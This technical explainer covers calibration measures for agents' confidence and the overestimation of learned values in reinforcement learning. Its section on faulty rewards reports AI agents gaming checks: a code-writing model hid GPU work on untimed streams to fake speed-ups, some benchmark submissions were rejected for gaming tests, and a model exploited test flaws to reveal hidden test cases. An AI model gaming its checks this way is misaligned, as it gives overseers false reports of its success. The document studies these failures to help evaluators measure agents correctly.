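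In a second task, balancing a pole despite random disturbances, the weakest model scored 0.485, much worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have. The model always predicted a single course of events, so its forecast was either certain success or certain failure.

Acharya and colleagues note that even their best model covers only aleatoric uncertainty, so it gives no warning when it has too little data about a situation. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (2022), they took a first step towards fixing this by using a group of world models to estimate epistemic uncertainty too.

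Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the data behind their scores come from the agent's own version of the task. FaMSeC's model-validity factor should catch some of the resulting errors by testing predictions against what the agent observes. But before a truck's first trip on a new road network, when its owner most needs the warning, there are no observations to test the predictions against.

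Other methods avoid simulation. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took readings directly from the networks of an agent trained on a combat task in the video game StarCraft II. One reading, called confidence, measures how strongly the policy favours some actions over others. If the policy gives four actions probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the reading is 0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1. A high reading does not necessarily mean that the agent is likely to succeed, because a policy can strongly favour the wrong action.

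Another reading is the value estimate, rescaled so that the lowest value in the recorded episodes becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled values can show where the agent expects to do better or worse than usual, but not whether it does well, since even an agent that failed in every episode would have a state with a reading of 1.

### When the reward records a false success

All these estimates depend on a definition of success, and in reinforcement learning that definition usually comes from the reward. If the reward is faulty, the estimate counts some failures as successes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines two error rates for programs that check an agent's work. The false-positive rate f₊ is the share of failed attempts that earn the reward, and the false-negative rate f₋ is the share of successful attempts that don't. If p is the true success rate, then

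recorded success rate = p(1 − f₋) + (1 − p)f₊

Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of its attempts, and 40% of its failures are wrongly recorded as successes, while every success is recorded correctly. Its recorded success rate is then 70%. An evaluator who knew these error rates could work back to 50%. But the false-positive rate can rise during training if the agent learns to exploit a systematic error. An evaluator who still used a false-positive rate of 5%, measured before training, would get a corrected estimate of 68%.

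In *CUDA-L1* (2025), an agent did learn to exploit such an error. The agent was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to rewrite programs for graphics processors so that they run faster. A graphics processor can work on several queues of operations, called streams, at once, but the benchmark timed only the main stream. The model learned to move work to other streams, so the timer could stop before the work had finished, and the reward recorded improvements that hadn't happened. Of 250 generated programs, 82 (32.8%) used this trick, and the measured overall speed-up was 18-fold. The fix was to make the timer wait for every stream.

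A critic trained on these rewards could have predicted them accurately, because the programs did earn them. Its forecasts could have been perfectly calibrated against the reward and still been wrong about running times. Finding the error required a separate check of what the programs did.

Better checks haven't stopped agents from trying such tricks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for the same kind of work, rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total, for gaming the test. The most common trick, found in 259 cases, was calculating with less precise numbers than the task required, and another 100 submissions hid work on other streams.

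*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measured how much a faulty reward can inflate a success rate by comparing two ways of training a language model to write code, one with a leaky set of tests and one with a stricter set. Training with the leaky tests produced 8.37 percentage points more reward, and 8.82% of the rewarded attempts failed the stricter tests. An audit confirmed that about 48% of these attempts were wrong programs, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The others included adequate programs that failed because of faults in the stricter tests. The leaky tests did inflate the success rate, but by less than the first comparison suggested.

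Faulty checks can also make an agent look less competent than it is. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found errors in both directions in a collection of training tasks for agents that use the command line. Some tasks gave full reward to agents that had found a leaked answer, while others rejected correct work because the reference answer was wrong.

An outside evaluator must also decide what counts as success. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited flaws in the tests, for example by using intermediate submissions to reveal hidden test cases. METR's standard method, which counts such attempts as failures, produced an estimate of 11.3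 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate was too high for the test to measure reliably.

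## How to measure the gap between confidence and reliability

Once an evaluator has decided what counts as success, checking an agent's forecasts takes only two numbers per episode, the agent's confidence and a 1 or 0 for the outcome. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that most benchmarks for language models already provide both. But they reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability scores and no measure of calibration.

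Suppose the delivery robot states its confidence before each of 100 rounds, with these results:

| Stated confidence | Episodes | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 25 | 50% |

### The overconfidence gap and expected calibration error

The *overconfidence gap* is the mean confidence minus the success rate. Here it is 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20, so an owner planning the next 100 rounds should expect about 55 successes rather than the 75 that the robot's forecasts imply. A negative gap would mean the robot was underconfident.

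Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average. If the robot had completed 35 of the rounds at 0.9 and 40 of those at 0.6, the gap would be zero, although half the forecasts were 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) avoids the problem by sorting episodes into bins of similar confidence and averaging the size of the error in each:

ECE = Σ_k (n_k/N) · |c_k − p_k|

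where n_k is the number of episodes in bin k, N is the total, c_k is the mean confidence in the bin and p_k is its success rate. The ECE of the altered example is 0.20. In the original example it is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.20, the same as the gap, because the forecasts are too high in both bins.

The separate bins are more useful to the owner than the total because they show that "0.9" should be read as roughly 60%. The Wilson interval for 30 successes in 50 attempts is 46% to 72%, which excludes the stated 90%, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. For 25 successes in 50 attempts, the interval is 37% to 63%, which includes the stated 60%, so the robot may be well calibrated there.

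This robot reports only two confidence values, but most agents produce a continuous range, so their ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that wide bins can hide errors that cancel inside them, while narrow bins leave too few episodes in each. In a bin of ten episodes with a true 50% chance of success, the observed rate differs from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average, through chance alone. With 1,000 episodes, the average difference is 1.3 points. Binned ECE therefore tends to be positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, as *V-ECE* (2026) notes. No method can estimate the true ECE reliably without some assumption about how the success rate varies with confidence, according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026). A reported ECE of 0.03 means little without the number of episodes and the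 bins used.

### The Brier score and its two parts

The *Brier score*, used earlier to compare world models, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

where c_i is the confidence in episode i and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A success at 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the sum, but a failure at 0.9 adds 0.81. At 0.6, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The robot's score is (30 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 + 25 × 0.16 + 25 × 0.36)/100 = 0.295.

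The score splits into two parts, which Francis-Meretzki and colleagues call calibration and accuracy. Statisticians usually call the latter *refinement*. When all the episodes in a bin have the same confidence,

Brier = Σ_k (n_k/N)(c_k − p_k)² + Σ_k (n_k/N) p_k(1 − p_k)

The calibration part is 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.05. The refinement part is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.245. The owner can remove the calibration part by relabelling the forecasts, so that 0.9 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.5. Relabelling can't reduce the refinement part, because that requires information that separates the rounds the robot will complete from those it won't, such as its battery level or whether the lift is working.

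The earlier derivation for squared error shows that stating the true probability gives the best expected Brier score. A formula with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. This property makes the Brier score a sensible way to choose between two forecasting methods tested on the same episodes, because exaggerating the true probability cannot improve either method's expected score.

### Ranking successes above failures

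An owner who wants to send a person on the riskiest rounds needs confidence scores that rank the rounds correctly by risk. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores do this. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

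The 55 successes and 45 failures form 2,475 pairs. In 750 of them the success had a forecast of 0.9 and the failure 0.6, and in 1,225 the two forecasts were equal. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (750 + 612.5)/2,475, or about 0.55, which is too weak to act on. If the owner allowed only the rounds forecast at 0.9, the success rate would rise from 55% to 60%, but the agent would do only half the work. With only 50 rounds at each level, even that gain could be luck.

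AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. A robot that forecast 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.9 and 0.6 would get the same score, so a good AUROC is no evidence against overconfidence.

The reverse also holds. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, which is perfectly calibrated although nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are right. The delivery robot could do the same by stating 0.55 before every round:

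| Forecast | Gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.295 | 0.55 |
| Relabelled (0.6 and 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| Constant (0.55) | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.50 |

The constant forecast is good enough for planning how many rounds will succeed, but it can't help anyone choose between rounds. It still has a better Brier score than the original forecast. For any agent with success rate p, a constant forecast of p scores p(1 − p), and an evaluator should check whether the agent's own forecasts score lower than that. The relabelled forecast is only 0.0025 lower, so the robot knew little about which individual rounds would succeed.

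### What a pooled score can hide

All these measures describe the mix of episodes in the test. The robot from earlier reports 95% confidence everywhere and spends nine rounds in ten in Building A. Its pooled ECE is only 6.5 points, although its forecasts in Building B are 65 points too high. If it had reported its overall success rate of 88.5% everywhere, its pooled ECE would be zero, but its forecasts in Building B would still be 58.5 points too high.

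Real evaluations show milder versions of this. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examined a program that forecasts early in a task whether a language-model agent will succeed. After a correction for how common each outcome was, the pooled calibration gaps were 0.017 for success forecasts and 0.042 for failure forecasts, but three subsets had gaps between 0.105 and 0.142. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar cases can be larger. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), image classifiers had an ECE of 2 to 22 points on subtypes from their training and 9 to 46 points on new subtypes of the same classes.

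The obvious remedy is to report familiar and unfamiliar cases separately, with enough episodes of each, but this requires knowing in advance which cases are unfamiliar. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) tries to avoid this requirement by using a language model's internal representation of its inputs to learn where the model's confidence is too high or too low.

Pooling answers to different questions can also inflate AUROC. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers two questions ten times each. On one question, it gets nine answers right and gives all ten a score of 1. On the other, it gets one right and gives all ten a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question, so the score cannot help identify the right answer to either question.

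They found the same pattern, less extreme, in five real language models. Scores based on the probabilities that a model gives to successive pieces of text were always better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at identifying the right answers to a given question. A well-calibrated score can also be poor at identifying the right answers to a given question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, compared four ways of obtaining confidence from nine models. The best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.005 after rescaling, but gave the right answer a higher score than a wrong answer to the same question in only 52.2% of pairs. Another method had an ECE of 0.030 but scored the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs.

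### Tasks of many steps

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) identifies three reasons an agent that states its confidence at every step can score well: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the episode is near its end. The agent has noticed something about the particular attempt only if its confidence tracks how that attempt is going.

Elapsed time can help predict the outcome of an attempt because successful and failed attempts differ in length. Suppose the delivery robot usually finishes a successful round by step 150, while a failed round runs to the 300-step limit. Any round still running at step 250 will probably fail, so a robot that only lowered its confidence with each step would rank steps well by their chance of success without observing anything else.

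Hathidara separates the three with several versions of AUROC, each restricting the comparison differently. All of them count a step as a success if its attempt eventually succeeded. The figures below are for the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any training in forecasting. It attempted 128 tasks, several times each, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

| Comparison | What it compares | AUROC, all steps | AUROC, first three steps |
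|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | 0.740 | 0.689 |
| Between-task | The same steps, each scored by the mean confidence for its task | 0.884 | 0.825 |
| Within-task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.651 | 0.606 |
| Depth-matched within-task | As above, but only steps with the same number | 0.633 | – |
| Step number alone | The pooled comparison, with earlier steps scored higher and confidence ignored | 0.817 | 0.499 |

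The pooled comparison mixes all three reasons. Its score of 0.740 is below the 0.817 reached by the step number alone. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, which implies that failed attempts ran about four times as long. This difference can't appear in the first three steps, and there the step number does no better than chance.

The between-task comparison gives every step of a task the same score. Comparisons inside a task are therefore ties, so only the ranking of tasks by difficulty can lift the result above 0.5. The within-task comparison uses two attempts at the same task, so difficulty can't affect the result, but time still can. Over all steps, the step number alone scores 0.750, again higher than the agent's confidence.

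Depth matching also removes the effect of time by comparing attempts at the same task only at the same step, such as step 12 of a success with step 12 of a failure. The remaining score of 0.633 (95% interval 0.565 to 0.715) is the best evidence that the agent could tell a good attempt from a bad one. However, it comes from only 20 of the 128 tasks, because a task counts only if the agent both succeeded and failed at it.

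The comparison that matters depends on the decision. An owner choosing which tasks to give the agent needs a high between-task score, while an owner deciding at step 12 whether to stop an attempt needs a high depth-matched score. An agent can have a high between-task score without a high depth-matched score. Hathidara also used these comparisons to find out what a new training method had improved.

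### Value bias

A critic's value estimates are usually not probabilities, so evaluators compare them with returns. *Value bias* is the average of the predicted value minus the return that followed:

bias = (1/N) Σ_i [Q̂(s_i, a_i) − G_i]

where Q̂(s_i, a_i) is the critic's estimate for an action in a state the agent visited, and G_i is the return from that point on, with the same discounting. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) estimates bias this way. If the robot's critic predicts 4.1 parcels per round on average and the robot delivers 3.3, the bias is 0.8, and the owner should expect 0.8 fewer parcels per round than the critic predicts. *Balancing Value Underestimation and Overestimation with Realistic Actor-Critic* (2021) divides the bias by the size of the mean return, which gives 24% here and allows comparison between tasks with different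 reward scales.

Positive and negative errors cancel in the average, as they do in the overconfidence gap. Like the training error, the average also leaves out states and actions the agent never tried.

Measuring the gap requires comparing the critic's predictions with actual returns. Engineers often monitor *explained variance*, the share of the variation in a training target that the critic accounts for. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), explained variance quickly approached 1 for a critic whose target included its own earlier predictions. The paper warns that such a critic can still predict the observed return badly, because a target built partly from its own predictions is easy to match.

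### Bellman calibration for long-run values

Sometimes nobody can wait for the return. A value estimate may cover years of a customer's purchases, or a robot's deliveries with no end date. The test that van der Laan and Kallus propose, described earlier, needs only single steps. A value function v is *Bellman calibrated* if

v(s) = E[R + γ·v(S') | v(S) = v(s)]

where R is the next reward and S' is the next state. For a robot that makes endless trips, suppose each trip is one step and earns 0.5 on average, γ is 0.9, and the critic gives every state a value of 10. The true value is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The average target, R + γ·v(S'), is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, so the test finds an error of only 0.5 where the value is too high by 5. An error at one step can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large in the long run, which is ten times here, and the bound that van der Laan and Kallus prove includes this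 factor.

The correction replaces the value shared by each group of states with the group's average target. This changes the targets, so the procedure repeats with the same groups. In the example, the value falls from 10 to 9.5, then to 9.05, and approaches 5.

Each data record contains the state, action, reward and next state from a single step. The records should be separate from the data that trained the critic. They can come from a different policy if that policy has some chance of taking every action the evaluated policy might take. Each record is then weighted by the evaluated policy's probability of taking the action, divided by the other policy's probability. The method can combine these weights with a model of rewards and next states, and the targets are correct on average if either the weights or the model is correct.

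In one experiment, van der Laan and Kallus fitted a value predictor to 2,000 samples from a simulated environment, then multiplied the reward by 1.5 and added 2. They fitted the correction to 100 samples from the new conditions. Over 100 repetitions, the correction cut the mean squared error of the predicted values to about 63% of its uncorrected level, and it helped in at least 97% of the runs.

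This change was a favourable case because the policy and the transitions between states stayed the same. Every true value became 2/(1 − γ) plus 1.5 times its old value, so a single straight line could have exactly corrected a predictor that was perfect before the change. Such a correction may fail when the delivery robot moves to Building B. Two places with equal values in Building A might have success rates of 95% and 30% in Building B, but the correction would still give both the same number. Better calibration also doesn't always make predictions more accurate. On data from a simulated hopping robot, the most successful variant reduced the Bellman calibration error of a well-trained critic by 21%, but left its squared error against the one-step targets almost unchanged.

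Morimura (2026), in *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation*, found that the correction lowered the error in a simulation of customer promotions but raised the average error on a small artificial task, from 0.429 to 0.451, and on three simulated robot tasks. Morimura's alternative uses a small sample from the policy under evaluation to train a model of the critic's errors, then groups states by their predicted error. Two states with the same value can therefore receive different corrections. This method reduced the critic's error in all these environments, to 0.364 on the artificial task.

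## Why learned values run too high for actions with little data

An agent's value estimates can be too high or too low, but the agent acts on the highest one. Suppose the delivery robot can reach the top floor by two lifts, and succeeds on 70% of trips with either. It has used the main lift a thousand times, so its estimate for that lift is very close to 0.70. It has used the back lift only four times. There is a 65% chance that at least three of those four trips succeeded, which would make its estimate for the back lift 0.75 or 1.00 and lead the robot to prefer it. Averaged over all possible results of the four trips, the higher of the two estimates is 0.79, and the excess over the true success rate of 0.70 comes entirely from the back lift, where the robot has little data.

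### Choosing the highest estimate

*Q-learning*, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, makes this kind of choice at every update. It is a form of temporal-difference learning with the target

r + γ · max_a' Q(s', a')

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of whichever action has the highest estimate in the next state. An estimate that is too high is more likely to be the maximum, and the update then passes its error back to the previous action. Researchers call the resulting excess *maximisation bias*.

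Suppose a state has m actions, all truly worth 0, whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. A single error is below x with probability (1 + x)/2, so all m errors are below x with probability ((1 + x)/2)^m. The largest error therefore averages (m − 1)/(m + 1), even though each estimate is right on average. This is 0.33 for two actions, 9/11 (about 0.82) for ten, and 0.98 for a hundred.

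Bootstrapping makes the excess build up. If every state has ten equally good actions, every update brings new errors of this size, and γ is 0.99, the overestimate b grows until it levels off at about 81, where b = 0.99 × (b + 0.82).

Real errors are rarely so tidy. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a lower bound that holds whatever the source of the errors, and even if they are not independent. It has three conditions. All m actions in the state (at least two) have the same true value V*, the errors add up to zero, and their mean squared size is some C greater than 0. Then

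max_a Q(s, a) ≥ V* + √(C/(m − 1))

With ten actions and C = 1/3, the mean squared size of errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the maximum estimate is at least 0.19 too high. This bound is far below the average overestimate of 0.82 because it describes the case with the smallest possible overestimate, in which nine estimates are 0.19 too high and the tenth is 1.73 too low.

Maximisation bias is worst when all actions are equally good, so that the choice between them doesn't matter. If one action were better than the others by more than 2, errors of at most 1 could never change which estimate was highest, and the maximum would be right on average.

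Learned values can be too high even when the training data contain no random error. In one demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a separate curve to the exact true values of each of ten equally good actions, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each curve. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value. More flexible curves passed through all the known points but were further off between them, which made the overestimates larger.

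They then compared predicted and realised values for DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games from screen images by Q-learning. During training they averaged its highest value estimates. Afterwards they ran its best policy and averaged the discounted return that followed each state. The predictions were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates grew enormously, and the scores fell when the overestimates began. But in Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating, which is possible as long as the estimates still rank the actions correctly.

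### Selecting with one estimate and evaluating with another

*Double Q-learning*, which van Hasselt had proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and trains them on different experiences. An update to Q₁ has three steps:

1. Find the action with the highest value in the next state according to Q₁.
2. Look up the value of that action in Q₂.
3. Move Q₁ towards the reward plus the discounted value from Q₂.

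At each update the algorithm chooses at random which set to change, and this determines the role each set plays. In the example with ten worthless actions, Q₁ still selects an action whose Q₁ value is too high by 0.82 on average. But the error in Q₂ doesn't depend on which action Q₁ selects, so the value used in the target is correct on average, at 0.

Double Q-learning can underestimate when actions differ in value. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and the two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. Q₁ selects the worse action one time in eight. Q₂'s estimates are correct on average, so the expected target is 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.875, which is 0.125 too low. Ordinary Q-learning's expected target would be only 0.042 too high.

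Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, showed that such underestimates can sustain themselves. In their example, an agent can stay in one state and earn 1.1 per step forever, or move to another and earn 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. If the estimates have errors of up to 1 in either direction, Double Q-learning can settle on a value of 110 for staying, but it can also settle on about 100.2. At the lower value, the two actions look almost equally good, so the agent picks the worse one 38% of the time, and these mistakes keep its estimate for staying too low. The lower estimate is accurate for an agent that makes this many mistakes, but the agent could get 110 by always staying. Ren and colleagues compare such points to saddle points in optimisation, which may delay learning without stopping it permanently.

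Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks as Double DQN. DQN already keeps a delayed copy of its network to make the targets steadier, so they used the current network to select the action and the delayed copy to evaluate it. The value estimates were much closer than DQN's to the returns the agent actually received. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. Not every game improved, and in Centipede the score fell from 63% to 21%.

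A delayed copy of a network shares many of its errors, which limits how much bias Double DQN can remove. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated action values in all but one of 57 Atari games. Their method, DDQL, trains two sets of estimates on different samples of experience. Compared with Double DQN, it reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Its summary score, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, was 31% higher.

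In the standard version of DDQL, the two sets of estimates share most of one network. With two entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the gain in the summary score shrank to 23%. When each network also had its own store of experience, the estimates fell further and performance dropped substantially. So reducing the bias helped only up to a point, perhaps because separate networks and separate data also leave each set of estimates with less to learn from.

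Whether overestimation is harmful depends partly on the task. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which an agent can stop and earn 0, or continue to a state with eight actions whose rewards vary widely around a common average. When the average was slightly above 0, ordinary Q-learning was the fastest to learn to continue, because its overestimates made it more likely to try continuing. Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When the average was slightly below 0, Double Q-learning was the fastest to learn to stop.

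Maxmin Q-learning keeps N estimates of each action's value and picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. For ten equally good actions with errors between −1 and 1, the calculated expected bias is 0.82 with one estimate, 0.46 with two, 0.19 with three, almost exactly 0 with four, and −0.40 with eight. A designer can therefore tune the bias by changing N, but the best N depends on the number of actions and how much they differ in value. Dividing the same data among more estimates also makes each one less accurate.

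### Actions that the data never contain

Acting during training can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so engineers sometimes train an agent on existing records, such as logs of a human operator. In this *offline* learning, the dataset is fixed and the agent does not act until training is over. The maximum in the Q-learning target can then select an action that is not in the dataset. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such an action has no recorded result to learn from, but its estimate may be high simply because of the network's random starting weights.

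Suppose the delivery robot learns from records of trips that started in the mailroom and passed a junction. From the junction, some trips went up a ramp, and 70% of them succeeded. Others went to the lift lobby and took the lift, and 60% of those succeeded. The lobby also has stairs. The robot has wheels and can't climb them, so their true value is 0, but no record includes an attempt, and the network values them at 0.95. The table shows how this error spreads as training goes through the records repeatedly, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting.

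| Passes through the records | Value of going from the junction to the lobby | Value of going from the mailroom to the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.738 |
| 2 | 0.863 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.906 | 0.853 |
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.891 |

After a single pass, the lobby looks better than the ramp. Both values approach 0.95, so the trained robot would leave the mailroom predicting a 95% chance of success, drive to the stairs and fail every time. More training on the same records would bring the prediction closer to 0.95, because none of them includes a failure on the stairs. A neural network may do even worse because its estimates share weights. Raising the values in the table may also raise the value of the stairs, which raises the target again.

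Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error* and tested how serious it was. They used a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, and DDPG, a standard algorithm with an actor and a critic. Each offline agent learned from the experience of another DDPG agent, in one of three arrangements:

- The offline agent learned from everything the other agent had recorded over a million steps of training, with a lot of random variation in its actions.
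- Both agents learned at the same time from the same growing set of records, but only one of them acted.
- The offline agent learned from a million steps recorded by a fully trained agent.

In all three arrangements, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. When trained on expert records, it soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took, and it failed to learn the task. The second arrangement is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The agent that collected the data did better in every trial, and its value estimates were stable.

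An agent can test its overestimates by acting on them. If the delivery robot learned online, it would try the stairs, earn 0 and lower their value from 0.95 to 0.475. The lift, at 0.60, would then look better. An underestimate can persist, because the agent tries an action that looks bad only when it explores at random. Acting doesn't remove every overestimate, because updates can introduce new errors while experience corrects old ones. DQN learned online in all 49 Atari games and still overestimated values.

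### Restricting or penalising unfamiliar actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed *batch-constrained* Q-learning, which takes the maximum only over actions that the dataset contains for the next state. In the lobby, the only such action is taking the lift, so the value of going to the lobby stays at 0.60 and the robot chooses the ramp. The researchers proved that if actions have no random effects and the records don't break off mid-episode, the method does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any recorded state. When outcomes depend on chance, a single lucky success in the records can still make the method's value estimates too high.

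A robot arm almost never repeats a movement exactly, so BCQ, the version for neural networks, needs a looser rule. It trains a second network to propose actions similar to those in the data, adjusts each proposal slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Allowing more proposals and larger adjustments moves BCQ from imitating the data, with one proposal and no adjustment, towards ordinary Q-learning, with no limit on either. In the paper's tests, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task, and its value estimates were stable.

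*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) allows any action but lowers the values of those that are rare in the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained the critic to minimise

α · (average Q under the agent's policy − average Q in the data) + ½ · (average squared TD error)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If the values are in a table, the solution for each action is

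Q = target − α · (π/β − 1)

where π is the probability that the agent's policy takes the action and β is the action's share of the data in that state.

Suppose a passenger lift accounts for 90% of the records in a lobby and a goods lift for 10%. Their targets are 0.60 and 0.80, so the policy now chooses the goods lift 80% of the time. With α = 0.05, the goods lift's value falls to 0.80 − 0.05 × (8 − 1) = 0.45, while the passenger lift's rises slightly to 0.64. The policy then shifts back towards the passenger lift, which reduces the penalty on the goods lift.

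Since some values rise, CQL doesn't guarantee that every estimate is too low. Kumar and colleagues proved a weaker result about the average estimated value under the agent's policy. If α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, then in every state in the dataset this average is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. More data reduces the α required. They also compared predicted and actual returns on three tasks, and found that CQL's predictions were too low on all three, while those of the alternatives tended to be too high.

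CQL helped most with mixed data. On one Hopper dataset that combined expert and random behaviour, it scored 110.5 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, while the next best method scored 11.1. When all the data came from a single policy, CQL did about as well as the best earlier methods or slightly better.

Implicit Q-learning estimates the value of a state from recorded actions alone, so it never needs the value of an unrecorded action (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024, *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*). It penalises an estimate more for being too low than for being too high, which moves the estimate towards the value of the best recorded action. If two equally common actions are worth 0.6 and 0.2, and errors on the low side count nine times as much, the estimate is 0.56 instead of the average of 0.40.

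### What pessimism costs

Many offline methods follow a general rule that researchers call *pessimism*. They choose the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

where Γ is a penalty that grows as the data for an action become scarcer. An online agent may do the opposite and add a bonus to uncertain actions, since trying them will show what they are worth.

The rule can reject good actions as well as bad ones. Suppose the robot's records show 700 successes in 1,000 trips by the main lift and three successes in three trips by a new one. The simple model of learning from successes and failures used earlier for the freight lift gives estimates of 0.70 and 0.80. If Γ is two standard deviations, these fall to 0.67 and 0.47, so the robot takes the main lift. That is sensible if the new lift's three successes were luck. But if its true success rate is 90%, the robot completes 20 fewer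 successful trips per hundred by staying with the main lift, and it won't discover this unless it tries the new one. If the new lift had 30 successes in 33 trips, its penalised estimate would be 0.78 and the robot would switch. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value is high.

The penalised figure is also a poor measure of confidence. A robot that reported a 47% chance of success with a lift that works 90% of the time would be badly calibrated, though it would err on the side of caution. The figure is useful as a cautious limit and for choosing between actions, but an owner who needs a probability has to estimate it separately.

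In return, pessimistic methods can work with much less complete data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the standard guarantees for methods without pessimism require data that cover every policy the agent might consider. A pessimistic method can compete with any single policy that the data cover well. Records of one good route through the building are enough for the robot to learn a good route, even if nobody has recorded the bad ones.

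An agent that learns only from records of mediocre behaviour may be mediocre too. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained several methods on ten million steps of play in each of nine Atari games, all recorded from a partly trained DQN agent. A version of BCQ did best in every game, but in most it only matched the DQN agent playing without its deliberate random moves. The paper describes this as closer to "robust imitation" than to real offline learning. Another method, KL-Control, often started well and then failed as its value estimates became increasingly negative, so runaway errors can also make estimates too low.

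### Offline methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers in 2026 were still trying to correct learned values that were too high or too low. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that out-of-distribution actions still cause errors to accumulate and values to run considerably too high. They add a second policy that selects actions with high values and low uncertainty, close to those of the main policy. Training the critic with these actions improved several existing methods.

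Conservative methods can also push values too low, a problem Kim and Oh (2026) address in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method learns from recorded rewards over several steps instead of one, which keeps its estimates closer to the value of the policy that collected the data. It consistently beat one-step methods on D4RL, the collection of tasks on which Kumar and colleagues tested CQL. Kim and Oh also prove that the policy it learns does at least as well as the one that collected the data.

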